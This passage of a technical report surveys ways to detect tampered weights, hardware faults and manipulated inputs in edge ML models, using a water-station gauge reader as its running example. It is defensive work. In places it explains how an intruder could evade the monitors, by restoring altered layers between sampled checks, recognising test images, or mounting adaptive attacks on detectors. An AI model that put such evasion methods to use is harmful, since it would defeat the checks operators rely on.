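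SANAI hides an error-correcting code inside the model. It measures which layers are most sensitive to flipped bits, then calculates check bits for the top few bits of the weights in those layers. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, where small changes hardly affect the output. A secret key masks the check bits and scatters neighbouring weights across different code blocks, so an attacker can't easily overload one block.

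Scattering neighbouring weights across different blocks can make an error-correcting code much more effective. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 chosen bits in an image classifier protected by a code that could correct four errors per block. When neighbouring weights shared a block, some blocks had up to 14 errors and accuracy fell to 10%. When the weights were scattered, no block had more than three errors and accuracy was 94.9%, about the same as before the attack.

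SANAI has enough spare bits to protect at most about 48% of a model, and the attack tests on image classifiers typically protected 10%. In one test, the code repaired every protected block, but accuracy was only 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the unprotected 90% of the model. Most of the results for random errors assume that the layers holding the check bits remain free of errors. With 12% of bits flipped, one classifier kept 93% accuracy under that assumption and 89% when errors could also affect the check bits.

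The team also designed a hardware checker that covers the whole model in blocks of 16 weights. It flags errors and leaves repairs to software, because a version that made repairs itself silently got them wrong in almost half the blocks that had more errors than it could correct. The overhead figures come from chip-design software, and no one has yet reported a manufactured chip.

| Method | Guaranteed detection or repair | Blind spots | Cost |
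|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory (common type) | Corrects one flipped bit per 64, or detects two | Three or more flips; ordinary writes by malicious software | 8 extra bits per 64; suitable memory hardware |
| Hash of all weights | Any change present during the check | Changes reversed before the check | Time to read the whole model; protected reference |
| Short checksum per group | Depends on the checksum | Changes that leave the checksum the same | Little storage; frequent calculation |
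| NeuroPots | Changes to the sum of a decoy group | All other weights; changes that cancel out in the sum | 1% to 10% more inference time; up to 1.3% more storage; up to 2 points of accuracy |
| SANAI software repair | Up to 4 or 12 errors per block, depending on the code | Unprotected layers; overloaded blocks | No extra storage; decoding when the weights are read |
| SANAI hardware checker | One to four flips per block of 16 weights | Some combinations of five or more flips | 0.41% more chip area; the lowest bit of most weights; a new chip |

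Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that SANAI's key gives a cryptographic guarantee, so the key can't replace a hash as evidence that a model is the approved one. For the gauge reader, error-correcting memory and a regular hash of the whole model are the sensible choice. On Kiri and colleagues' board, the set-up step, including the hash check and decryption of half the model, took 77 milliseconds, so a device like that could easily check a small model every minute.

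### Checking a few layers at a time

A large model is harder to check in full. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for language models of 1 to 15 billion parameters, on devices whose secure memory normally holds only 10 to 32 megabytes. The system checks a few randomly chosen layers at a time for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the vendor has trained into each layer. The same sampling also works with a hash for each layer.

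Suppose a model has M layers, of which t are altered, and each check samples k different layers at random. The probability that one check misses every altered layer is

C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 32 layers, one altered layer and four layers per check, this is 28/32, or 0.875. The probability that 20 independent checks all miss is 0.875²⁰, or about 0.07. It takes 35 checks to bring it below 1%. If four layers are altered, a single check misses with probability 0.57, and 20 checks all miss about once in 78,000 times.

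The calculation assumes that the layers stay altered throughout and that the attacker can't predict the selection. At one check a minute, an altered layer goes undetected for eight minutes on average. An intruder who restores it after two checks has a 77% chance of avoiding detection. Zhang and colleagues make the selection inside the device's secure area so that an attacker can't influence it. However, they assume a trusted operating system, which is unrealistic for a station that an intruder may have taken over.

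Another option is to shuffle the 32 layers and check them all in eight batches of four. This is certain to catch a lasting change within one full round, whereas eight independent samples of four would miss it 34% of the time. However, an intruder who learns which layers the device has checked can alter them without detection until the next round. The device should therefore keep the order secret and reshuffle it each round.

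### What a matching hash means

An exact integrity check has almost no false alarms, because identical bits always give the same hash. If the hashes differ, someone has tampered with the model, the hardware has corrupted it, or the utility has forgotten to record an update, and all of these need attention. By comparison, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 864 correct readings a day at each station. The utility should record a missing answer separately from a mismatch, because a missing answer is much more often caused by a broken network connection than by tampering.

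A match shows only that the model is the approved one. It doesn't rule out drift, manipulated inputs or a backdoor present when the supplier signed the model, since none of these changes the approved file. Activation monitors, such as the one Sateesan and Dushku built, can sometimes detect these problems because they examine the model's behaviour.

### Authorised updates and on-device learning

Every authorised update changes the correct hash. The utility should add the new value to its records before the first station installs the update, and track which version each station ought to have. Accepting any hash that was ever valid would let an intruder reinstall an old, correctly signed model with a known weakness. Devices can block this with a version counter that only goes up. If the stations use RATA, the server also needs the time of each update.

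NeuroPots and SANAI both alter the weights, so the supplier should apply them before the utility tests the model and records its hash. SANAI's check bits had no errors after ten rounds of further training at typical settings. This is convenient for updates, but it also means readable check bits don't prove the weights are unchanged.

On-device learning makes verification harder because the device keeps adjusting its own weights, leaving no fixed reference to compare them with. One solution is to freeze most of the network, check the frozen layers with a hash, and have the utility set limits on the small part that still learns. Alternatively, the device can send its proposed weights to the utility, which tests and signs them like any other update. This keeps the exact check but delays each improvement.

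*SLAPP* (2025) applies proofs of execution to federated learning, in which many devices help train a shared model without sending in their raw data. The proof shows that a device's contribution came from running approved code on data its own sensors collected. This stops an intruder from inventing a contribution, but it doesn't detect tampering with what the sensors observe. If someone has taped a strip over the gauge board, the approved code will still train on images of the altered board.

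## Detecting an altered model from its behaviour

A hash can show that a model's stored weights have changed, but not whether the change affects the readings or whether the device is doing the arithmetic correctly. A behavioural monitor takes measurements inside the network during each inference and flags any outside the normal pattern.

Many changes to a model's weights are harmless. A 32-bit floating-point weight (FP32) has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 mantissa bits that hold its digits. Flipping one of the lowest mantissa bits makes almost no difference. A water utility can reload a damaged model in seconds, so it may as well respond to every hash mismatch. Sateesan and Dushku designed TERMon partly for satellites and remote sensors, where restoring a model is difficult and the operator first wants to know whether the damage matters. Other devices are too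 slow, or their models too large, to hash the whole model often.

Some faults change a model's output without changing its stored weights. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a fault in a processor's multiply-and-add circuits can corrupt a sum before it reaches memory. Error-correcting memory then stores the wrong result as if it were right. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports tests in which a proton beam struck an accelerator, a circuit that speeds up a network's arithmetic. In one run, the accelerator classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 as birds, although the test set contained no birds. The program kept running and logged no errors. The fault appeared after the device had loaded the model, so a hash taken at loading would have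 matched. A similar fault could leave the gauge reader stuck at 2.8 metres.

### How TERMon decides

TERMon takes eight measurements at each inference. Two are the average and standard deviation of the input image's pixel values. Three come from inside the network: the average output of the first layer, the share of zeros in that output, and the largest output of a later layer. The last three come from the network's prediction: the probability of the top class, the gap between that and the second-highest probability, and the entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes.

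To set the normal ranges, Sateesan and Dushku ran the clean network on 50,000 images and grouped the results by predicted class. For each class, they set an upper and a lower limit on each of the eight measurements to exclude the most extreme values. They divided a target false-positive rate of 1% equally among these 16 limits, so each limit excluded 0.0625% of the values. With ten classes and roughly 5,000 images in each, only about three images lay beyond each limit. Although the limits therefore depended on very few images, the monitor flagged 1.03% of 8,000 new images, close to the target.

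During operation, TERMon compares each inference with the ranges for the predicted class. If the network answers "dog", all eight measurements must lie within the ranges for dogs, and a single one outside is enough for a flag. Two flags in the last three inferences raise an alarm. If each inference has an independent probability p of a flag, the probability that a given set of three raises an alarm is

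3p²(1 − p) + p³

For a healthy model with p = 0.0103, this is about 0.0003. For the seriously damaged model that was hardest to detect in the tests, with p = 0.665, it is 0.74. The chance of an alarm within twelve inferences is then at least 99%.

It is reasonable to assume that images are independent in a shuffled collection of photographs, but not in video from a camera at a water station, where a reflection that pushes one clean image out of range will probably do the same a second later. In the worst case, flags always come in long runs, and the false-alarm probability for a set of three images rises from 0.03% to about 1%. The utility would have to measure the actual probability on clean video in its original order.

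The gauge reader also has no classes, so the utility could set separate ranges for bands of water level or use a single range for each measurement. The choice may not matter much for weight damage, since a version of TERMon with one set of ranges for all classes caught the same share of harmful inferences, 88.1% on average.

### What TERMon caught

Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in an FP32 network with about 600,000 weights, which originally classified 84% of test images correctly. They made three sequences of flips and tested the network at six points in each, which gave 18 corrupted models. Each cell in the table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost, followed by the share of inferences that TERMon flagged.

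| Bits flipped so far | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0; 1.0% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6; 66.6% | 72.7; 100% | −0.1; 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6; 66.5% | 72.7; 100% | 0.0; 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6; 66.6% | 73.3; 100% | 0.0; 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8; 81.4% | 73.3; 100% | 73.7; 100% |

Eight of the 18 altered models lost almost no accuracy, and TERMon flagged them about as often as the clean model. The other ten lost between 49.6 and 73.7 percentage points, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inferences. The number of flips did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. Ten flips ruined the network in one sequence, while 200 had no effect in another.

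The separation is clean, but the test was small. The ten damaged models came from only three sequences, and some are near-duplicates, such as the three in sequence 1 that each lost 49.6 points. No model lost between 0.1 and 49.6 points, so the test did not cover moderate damage. A gauge reader that reads 20 centimetres too high could fall in that range.

The team repeated the test with 8-bit floating-point weights (FP8). Thirteen models lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged their inferences at about the normal rate. The other five lost 73.8 points, and TERMon flagged every inference. All five had at least one weight that had become "not a number", the code for an invalid value, so a simple scan for that code would have caught them too. With weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, even 500 random bit flips hardly affected accuracy, which left too few harmful cases for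 a useful test. This is a significant gap in the testing because integer weights are common on edge devices.

TERMon's decision circuit is small, occupying about 7% of the logic cells in the programmable chip on an inexpensive development board. It produced a decision in two clock cycles, and the estimated power was 151 milliwatts. These figures exclude running the network and calculating the eight measurements, which the prototype did in software on the board's ordinary processor. Moving the measurements into hardware would require more circuitry.

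### BARE-AI's trained detector

TERMon needs only clean inferences to set its ranges, whereas *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) trains its detector on examples of both clean and attacked models. Hardware counters record statistics for every layer, including the output's mean, variance, share of values near zero and tail weight. Some statistics measure how far the layer's output has moved from a stored profile of the clean model. A classifier uses all of these statistics to label the model clean or attacked.

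After a flag, the system looks for the damaged layer. For each layer, it compares k statistics v₁ to vₖ with their clean values c₁ to cₖ and averages the relative differences:

(1/k) Σ |(vⱼ − cⱼ)/(cⱼ + δ)|

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Layers whose score rises unusually far above its normal value become suspects. This is a guide and not proof, since a fault in an early layer also changes the input to every later one.

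To repair a suspect layer, the system looks for weights unusually far from the layer's average and replaces them with that average. It needs only two stored numbers per layer, the clean mean and standard deviation. In one image classifier, 15 bit flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and the repair restored it to 67.4%. The repair recovered much less accuracy in language models. One model's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 22% after 100 flips and recovered only to 27%.

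The repair also worked poorly when the attack reversed the signs of large weights. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 29.3% and recovered to 46.9%. This is probably because a layer's weights usually average close to zero, so a large weight is about equally far from the average before and after its sign changes. The paper also reports a "recovery accuracy" of 94.1% for what appears to be the same attacked classifier, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.9%. For a gauge reader, reloading the approved file is better anyway, because it restores the exact weights and the matching hash.

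The detection results depend on the attack and on the false-positive rate:

| Test | Detection accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in exponent bits | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Flips in the sign bit | 90–93% | 5% |
| Flips in mantissa bits | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| One random flip, image classifiers | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| Eight random flips, image classifiers | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 random flips, ResNet-18 image classifier | 93.2% | 3.6% |
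| 100 targeted flips, ViT-B image classifier | 93.4% | 3.8% |
| Flips chosen to keep the counters near normal, ViT-B | 93.8% | Not given; missed 5.8% of attacks |
| 100 sign flips, LLaMA-3.2-1B language model | 82.4% | Not given |

At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, a station that takes one reading a second would produce about 3,100 false flags a day. TERMon's results are for a false-positive rate of about 1%, so the two systems can't be ranked by their headline figures. The false-positive rate also varies with the attack, which is odd. A detector with fixed settings should have one rate for a given model, because a clean inference is the same whatever attack might come later. The differences suggest that the settings or the test data changed between experiments.

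The 91.3% accuracy for a single random flip is surprisingly high. In an FP32 weight, 23 of the 32 bits are mantissa bits, so even the best figures in the table for each group of bits give an expected accuracy of about 81%. In TERMon's tests, a single random flip left the flag rate at its normal level in all three sequences. Different networks and measurements may explain the gap, but a buyer should ask for an independent repeat before relying on the result.

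Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the system adds less than 3% to an accelerator's energy use, less than 4% to its area and about 10% to inference time. With only 20 counters, the time overhead falls to 6.3% and accuracy is 93.6%. The overhead and accuracy figures come from different detectors. The team measured accuracy with three large classifiers that voted together on a graphics processor, but designed the chip around a much smaller neural network trained to imitate them. How closely the small network does so is an open question.

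One of the highest-ranked statistics in the analysis was the loss, which measures the error of the network's answer. Calculating it normally requires the correct answer, which a device reading a live image doesn't have. A detector that relies on the loss may therefore do worse in the field than on a labelled test set.

### Combining the measurements

TERMon checks each measurement separately. Another common approach combines all the deviations into one score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values lies from the normal average, adjusted for their usual spread and correlations. But a combined score can obscure a large deviation in one measurement when many others are normal.

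Suppose the measurements are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A detector adds up their squares and flags any total above a threshold that clean inferences exceed only 1% of the time. This threshold is about 20 for 8 measurements and about 168 for 128. If a fault pushes one measurement to 5, that measurement contributes 25 to the total. The total is then about 32 with 8 measurements, which the detector flags, but about 152 with 128, which it usually misses. Separate range checks with the same overall false-positive rate would catch the fault in both cases, because their limits would be about ±3.2 for 8 measurements and ±3.95 for 128.

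Sateesan and Dushku saw this effect in their tests. When they sharply changed the contrast of the input images, a check on the standard deviation of the pixels alone caught 82.4% of the altered images. TERMon's eight separate ranges caught 76.2%, the Mahalanobis distance 27.6%, and a summed count of differing bits 0.1%. On heavily corrupted weights, the ranges caught 66.5%. The Mahalanobis distance caught 66.4% when it used the same eight measurements, but only 1.3% when it used 128 averages from the network's last convolutional layer. Part of that drop may come from the choice of measurements rather than their number.

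Checking each value against its own range misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, a dark image is normal at night and a high-confidence prediction is normal by day, but high confidence on a very dark image might be suspicious. A distance measure that accounts for correlations between values, or a trained classifier, can detect such combinations.

A classifier also needs examples of attacks, and may learn those examples too closely. BARE-AI passed a mild test of this, in which a detector trained on targeted flips scored 95.5% on targeted flips and 93.8% on random ones. But Rahaman and colleagues leave harmless changes in the input data to future work. Until someone tests those, the utility can't tell whether the classifier would flag a new lamp at a station as an attack. Separate ranges are also more practical for a small utility, because an engineer can see which measurement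 caused a flag.

### Test inputs with known answers

A simpler check needs no special hardware or access to the model's inner layers. Once a minute, the device runs the model on a stored image from the baseline record and compares the output with the recorded one. This tests the software and arithmetic as well as the weights. It would have detected the fault in the accelerator that classified every input as "bird", provided that the test ran while the fault was present.

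The device should compare unrounded outputs where it can, since a small change in the weights often shifts them without changing the predicted class. The test is much weaker for a classifier that reports only a class. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) modified image classifiers in six ways and counted how often the predicted class changed. It compared ordinary images with "sensitive" ones, which an optimiser had adjusted so that small changes to the model would change the predicted class. *VerIDeep* (2018) proposed an early version of such images. The table gives the results for the most sensitive of five types. The last two columns show roughly how many tests give a 95% chance of at least one changed class, assuming that the tests are independent and each has the average chance of a change.

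| Change to the model | Ordinary images that changed class | Sensitive images that changed class | Ordinary tests needed | Sensitive tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer slightly | 0.24% | 21.4% | 1,247 | 13 |
| Redirecting the answer for one chosen image | 0.86% | 19.0% | 347 | 15 |
| Adding a backdoor | 6.4% | 79.4% | 46 | 2 |
| Flipping up to five chosen bits | 2.3% | 48.0% | 128 | 5 |
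| Storing weights with fewer bits | 21.1% | 66.4% | 13 | 3 |
| Deleting the smallest weights | 11.6% | 62.0% | 25 | 4 |

At one test a minute, ordinary images would take about two hours to reveal the bit flips, and sensitive images about five minutes.

Sensitive images work less well against an intruder who controls the device. Hoque and colleagues prove that if sensitive images change class more often than ordinary images by a margin Δ, someone can tell the two kinds apart with an average accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2. For the images in the table, Δ is about 0.42, so the average accuracy is at least about 71%. In practice, the researchers could tell them apart nearly perfectly when they knew how the tester had made the sensitive images. An intruder who can recognise a test can answer it correctly and give false readings the rest of the time.

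Ordinary images work better when this kind of filtering is in place. The tester needed 221 of them for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers, compared with 2,589 of the best type of sensitive image. For the water utility, sensitive images are useful against accidental faults, but the server should guard against an intruder by sending ordinary images from the station's own camera and using each one only once.

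Accelerators can have a similar self-test. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents one for a grid of multiply-and-add units. After the accelerator loads a group of weights, it runs four short tests. In one, every input is set to 1, so each column should output the sum of its weights, which the designer can calculate in advance. The other three are designed to detect faults that this sum would miss. In simulations with three image classifiers, the tests found about 94% of possible permanent faults. They can't find every fault because the loaded weights don't exercise every part of the circuit. They also miss a fault that appears and disappears between tests.

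### Attacks and faults outside the tests

The only weight damage in TERMon's tests was random bit flips, which don't represent deliberate attacks well. An attack that changes only a few chosen answers may leave the measurements normal on almost all other images. BARE-AI was tested against targeted attacks and against attacks designed to keep its counters near normal, and it scored at least 93.8%. But the team that built the detector also ran those attacks, and an outside attacker may find a more effective one.

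Random bit flips don't represent hardware faults very well either. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor and found that only a minority of the corrupted results differed by a single bit. Others had several flipped bits, or became zero, infinity or "not a number". The errors also tended to form regular patterns across the output. Some of these faults may be easier to detect than a single flip, but a monitor's score on random flips doesn't predict how well it will detect them.

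Both systems were tested on standard image collections, and BARE-AI was also given some language tests. Neither team tested a camera that watched the same scene for a year. At a water station, nearly all the images are alike, which could narrow the normal ranges and make the monitor more sensitive. Rain, insects and cleaning crews would then cause more false alarms.

Backdoors are harder to detect with known-answer tests when the inputs don't contain the trigger. In Hoque and colleagues' backdoor test, 6.4% of ordinary images changed class without a trigger because retraining the network to add the backdoor also changed other results. The tests can detect such changes, but only if the utility recorded its baseline before someone added the backdoor.

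Attackers can also put malicious code in the software that runs the network, leaving the weights unchanged. *(A)iSpy* (2026), which shares two authors with *BARE-AI*, tested a detector based on similar activation counters against such an attack, and the detector did no better than guessing.

An intruder may also attack the monitor itself. Sateesan and Dushku assume that nobody can alter the measurements on their way to TERMon, but in their prototype those measurements come from software on the main processor. An intruder who controls that processor could send the monitor normal values whatever the network was doing. BARE-AI avoids this by placing the counters and the detector on the accelerator chip, where ordinary software can't write to them. It still depends on trusted firmware to configure the counters, so it needs secure boot to keep an intruder from switching them off.

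## Detecting unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A learned component with the approved weights and healthy hardware can still give a wrong reading because of its input. An input detector looks for signs of a problem in the input itself or in the model's response to it. Its chance of catching a bad input depends heavily on what is wrong with that input.

### Fog, a crafted image and a false signal

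Suppose again that the tank holds 1.2 metres and the gauge reader reports 2.8.

One possible cause is fog, with no attacker involved. If the supplier trained the network only on images from clear days, a foggy image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Fog changes the whole image and usually lasts for hours, so a detector has a fair chance of noticing it.

An attacker could also calculate a small disturbance to the image that makes the unaltered network read 2.8. The result, called an adversarial example, may look normal to a person and have normal average brightness and contrast. The printed strip on the gauge board is a cruder, physical version. Unlike fog, these disturbances come from someone who may know about the detector and try to avoid it.

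The third possibility is a false signal. A device spliced into the camera cable replaces the live image with one from last week, when the tank held 2.8 metres. The image is genuine and the network reads it correctly. No score calculated from that image alone can distinguish it from a live image of the same level. The utility would need a camera that signs and timestamps its images, or a cross-check with other sensors.

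### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier produces a number z for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. A detector can flag any input whose highest probability is low. The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = −log Σ exp(z/T)

where the sum covers all classes and T is a constant chosen in advance. The energy is high when no class has a large logit. Both scores fail when the network is confident and wrong, which is common with unfamiliar inputs. The gauge reader has no classes, so it gives no confidence at all unless the supplier trains it to estimate its own error.

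A second kind of score measures how far an input's features, the outputs of an inner layer of the network, lie from those of normal inputs. The Mahalanobis distance is one such measure. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) instead trains a separate network to map normal inputs close to a single point, and uses the distance from that point as the score. Both methods miss abnormal inputs whose features resemble those of normal inputs.

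Reconstruction error is the squared difference between an image and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on normal images should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error can be high for harmless reasons, such as a new sign on the fence behind the tank.

In the last method, the device checks whether two different models disagree on the same image, or whether one model's readings differ across several altered copies. Slightly brightening or blurring a gauge image should barely change the reading, so a large change suggests the reading is unreliable. Each extra copy requires another inference, and two models trained on the same images may make the same mistake.

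### Turning a score into a p-value

A reconstruction error of 37 means nothing until someone compares it with errors on normal images. The conformal p-value makes this comparison with n clean calibration inputs that the detector did not train on:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large)/(n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A detector that flags every input with p ≤ 0.005 will flag at most 0.5% of normal inputs on average. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution.

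The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Video from a fixed camera violates this assumption because neighbouring frames are so alike. Seasonal change can violate it too. If the utility collects its calibration images in June, most November images may rank among the strangest.

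The number of calibration cases also limits how strict a threshold can be. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases. With fewer, the detector would never flag anything at that threshold, even a completely black image. The utility has reason to want a threshold this strict, because its 200 stations produce 17.28 million readings a day and even one false flag per million readings means about 17 false flags a day.

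### Early work on driving systems

In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) applied these ideas to cameras on vehicles. They built one detector from a variational autoencoder and another from deep SVDD. The autoencoder version takes its p-values from several slightly different reconstructions of the current image, and the SVDD version takes them from the most recent images. Each detector combines 5 to 20 p-values into a number that grows when many of them are small.

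Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that their p-values lose the usual guarantee because successive video frames are not exchangeable. They reduced the problem by using a window long enough for the similarity between frames to fade, and they set the alarm thresholds by trial. Their formula also omits the 1 usually added to both the numerator and the denominator, so a p-value can be exactly zero. That overstates the evidence, because their largest calibration set had 2,040 images, which can't support a p-value below about 0.0005.

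In the main test, a simulated car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. The network that estimated the distance had been trained only on dry weather and light rain. In one episode with heavier rain, its error reached almost 9 metres and the car crashed. The detectors raised 0 to 2 false alarms in 108 normal episodes, depending on the settings, and missed at most 2 of the 92 episodes with heavier rain. On average, they raised the alarm 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, after the rain exceeded the training range. At 90 to 100 km/h, the car travels roughly 15 to 33 metres in that time.

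Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a physical attack in which black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. The detectors caught all 105 attacks, 69 of which caused a crash. For a test on real video, the researchers trained the detectors on a cloudy motorway drive and tested them on a sunny residential one. The detectors raised no false alarms in 50 normal episodes and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones.

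The results were promising, but the tests were short. An example episode in the braking test lasts seven seconds, so 108 normal episodes amount to about 13 minutes of driving, far too little to measure false alarms per day. The thresholds also appear to have come from a search over the same episodes. The SVDD detector took 2 to 3 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The autoencoder took about 65 milliseconds when it made 20 reconstructions, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

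The tank camera's detector could give more weight to the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. In the driving tests, this weighting reduced the effect of a roadside sign that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct. At a water station, it should make algae on the gauge board count for more than a new sign on the fence.

### TERMon's results on unfamiliar and manipulated images

Sateesan and Dushku's monitor for detecting corrupted weights did much worse when the weights were intact and the problem was in the input. They tested it on photographs of house numbers from another dataset (SVHN), artificially degraded images, and two standard attacks.

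The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error, and makes the change in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, keeping the total change within a set limit, and is usually the stronger attack. Here, neither could change a pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table counts only attacks that changed the network's answer. The degraded images are at the highest of five severity levels.

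| Input | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.03% |
| House numbers from another dataset | 13.6% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% |
| Fog | 15.3% |
| Changed brightness | 5.7% |
| Snow | 4.1% |

The monitor could barely distinguish FGSM attacks from clean images. It did somewhat better on PGD because it used separate ranges for each class, so an attack that changed the predicted class from "dog" to "ship" had to produce measurements that were normal for ships to avoid being flagged. With one set of ranges for all classes, the monitor flagged only 4.1% of PGD attacks. A gauge reader with a single set of ranges would lose this advantage.

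A Mahalanobis detector flagged only 5.4% of the house-number images with 232 measurements, up from 4.9% with eight. Some ordinary images are hard to classify and produce the same uncertain outputs as unfamiliar ones, so a threshold that avoids flagging them also misses most of the unfamiliar images.

A common summary score, the AUC, can hide this failure. One of TERMon's measurements, the entropy of the output, had an AUC of 0.836 for separating clean images from house numbers, but it caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight. In principle, a detector could catch nothing below 1% and still have an AUC of 0.99. A buyer should ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate the plant can tolerate.

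A detector that flags 1% of readings normally and 15% in fog will still reveal the fog over many readings, but it would probably miss a single manipulated frame.

### Reading the power supply

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) look for signs of adversarial examples in a device's power use. They reason that a manipulated input produces unusual activations, which change the data moving through the chip and therefore how much power it uses. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights or activations, so it could suit a utility whose supplier keeps the model secret.

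The hardware is a small resistor in the supply line, and the voltage across it shows how much current the chip draws. Before deployment, the user records about 100 clean inferences for each class, filters out most of the noise, and picks one recording per class as a template. The similarity of the other recordings to the template defines the normal range. In operation, the device records the power used by the network's final layer and compares the recording with the template for the predicted class. It flags the input if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.00001.

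Paul and Zuzak tested three small models, for handwritten digits, photographs and spoken keywords, on two microcontrollers. Over 318,400 inputs, some clean and some attacked, the detector missed 40 attacks and produced no false positives. The complete process took about 2.6 milliseconds on the chip, including roughly one millisecond for inference. Sending the recording to a second chip for analysis would take between 13 and 871 milliseconds in total, depending on the connection, based on calculated transfer times.

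The device can either hold each reading until the check is complete or release it immediately and send a warning afterwards. The gauge reader can easily wait 2.6 milliseconds.

These are by far the best published figures for adversarial inputs in this section. However, the 99.984% detection rate in the abstract matches the detector's accuracy across all inputs, clean and attacked, on one of the chips. The paper doesn't report how many inputs were clean, so readers can't calculate the true detection rate or judge how much weight to give the zero false positives.

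The p-value also relies on the assumption that the similarities follow a normal distribution. This assumption lets Paul and Zuzak reach 0.00001 with 100 clean recordings, whereas a conformal p-value can't go below about 0.01. But checking 100 values gives little evidence about the distribution's extreme tails. An engineer who copies the method also needs to treat the new recording as a single observation, because a standard one-sample t-test tests whether the average of the 100 clean values differs from the new value. At this threshold, that test would flag more than 60% of clean inputs.

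Power use changes with temperature and age, so the user has to recalibrate the detector periodically. A hardware fault or an altered model could also trigger a flag. The tests didn't include fog, harmless image noise or other unfamiliar inputs, so the detector may be unable to distinguish an attack from bad weather.

### Known and unknown radio interference

Some stations send sensor readings by radio, and an attacker can jam the link. In *CITADEL*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) built a detector for wireless industrial sensors that identifies familiar kinds of jamming and flags unfamiliar ones as unknown. It uses channel state information, which ordinary Wi-Fi chips already measure. This information describes the signal's strength and timing shift in each of 52 narrow frequency bands, a pattern that jamming disturbs.

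A tiny network on the sensor's microcontroller passes suspicious windows of data to a more powerful edge device, where a classifier labels each window as normal traffic or as constant, sweeping or pulsed jamming. Three scores then measure how unfamiliar the data looks: the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, and how much the classifier's answer changes when it is given a reconstruction of the input. The detector averages the three and compares the result with a threshold set without any examples of the unknown attacks.

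The researchers trained the system on 18 jamming scenarios and withheld 15 others. It detected all the known jamming and labelled 97.1% of the withheld jamming as unknown, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It recognised much of the remaining 2.9% as jamming but gave it the wrong label. On average across the 15 scenarios, it mistook about 0.3% of the withheld jamming for normal traffic.

The separate scores did much less well on the withheld jamming:

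| Score | Share labelled unknown |
|---|---|
| Energy alone | 8.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 57.2% |
| Change after reconstruction alone | 94.1% |
| All three | 97.1% |

Confidence was a poor guide because the classifier often labelled a new kind of jamming as a familiar one with high confidence. The reconstruction score contributed most to detection. It was less effective on new waveforms that resembled the training data, where the other scores helped.

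The calculation takes 14.2 milliseconds, but each decision covers an eight-second window of data. Bursts shorter than a tenth of a second may leave too little trace in that window to be detected. A new window is ready four times a second, so a false-positive rate of 0.4% means about 1,400 flagged windows a day for each sensor. Many of these would be consecutive because the windows overlap.

Bouferroum and colleagues collected the data in one laboratory with one type of jammer, and they expect each new site to need its own calibration. CITADEL also can't detect a false level sent in a valid message over a clear channel, because nothing has disturbed the radio signal.

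### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the results so far come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. A real attacker may learn how the detector works and choose inputs that both fool the model and avoid detection. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises how adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences that had looked strong. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed detectors. Another team defeated seven of the nine defences it examined from those accepted at a leading 2018 conference. These seven hid the gradients that standard attacks rely on, without removing the underlying weakness. In a third study, researchers broke all thirteen defences they tested, which had been published between 2018 and 2020.

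The pattern has continued in newer systems. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents, but the defence fails against an attacker who has read its specification.

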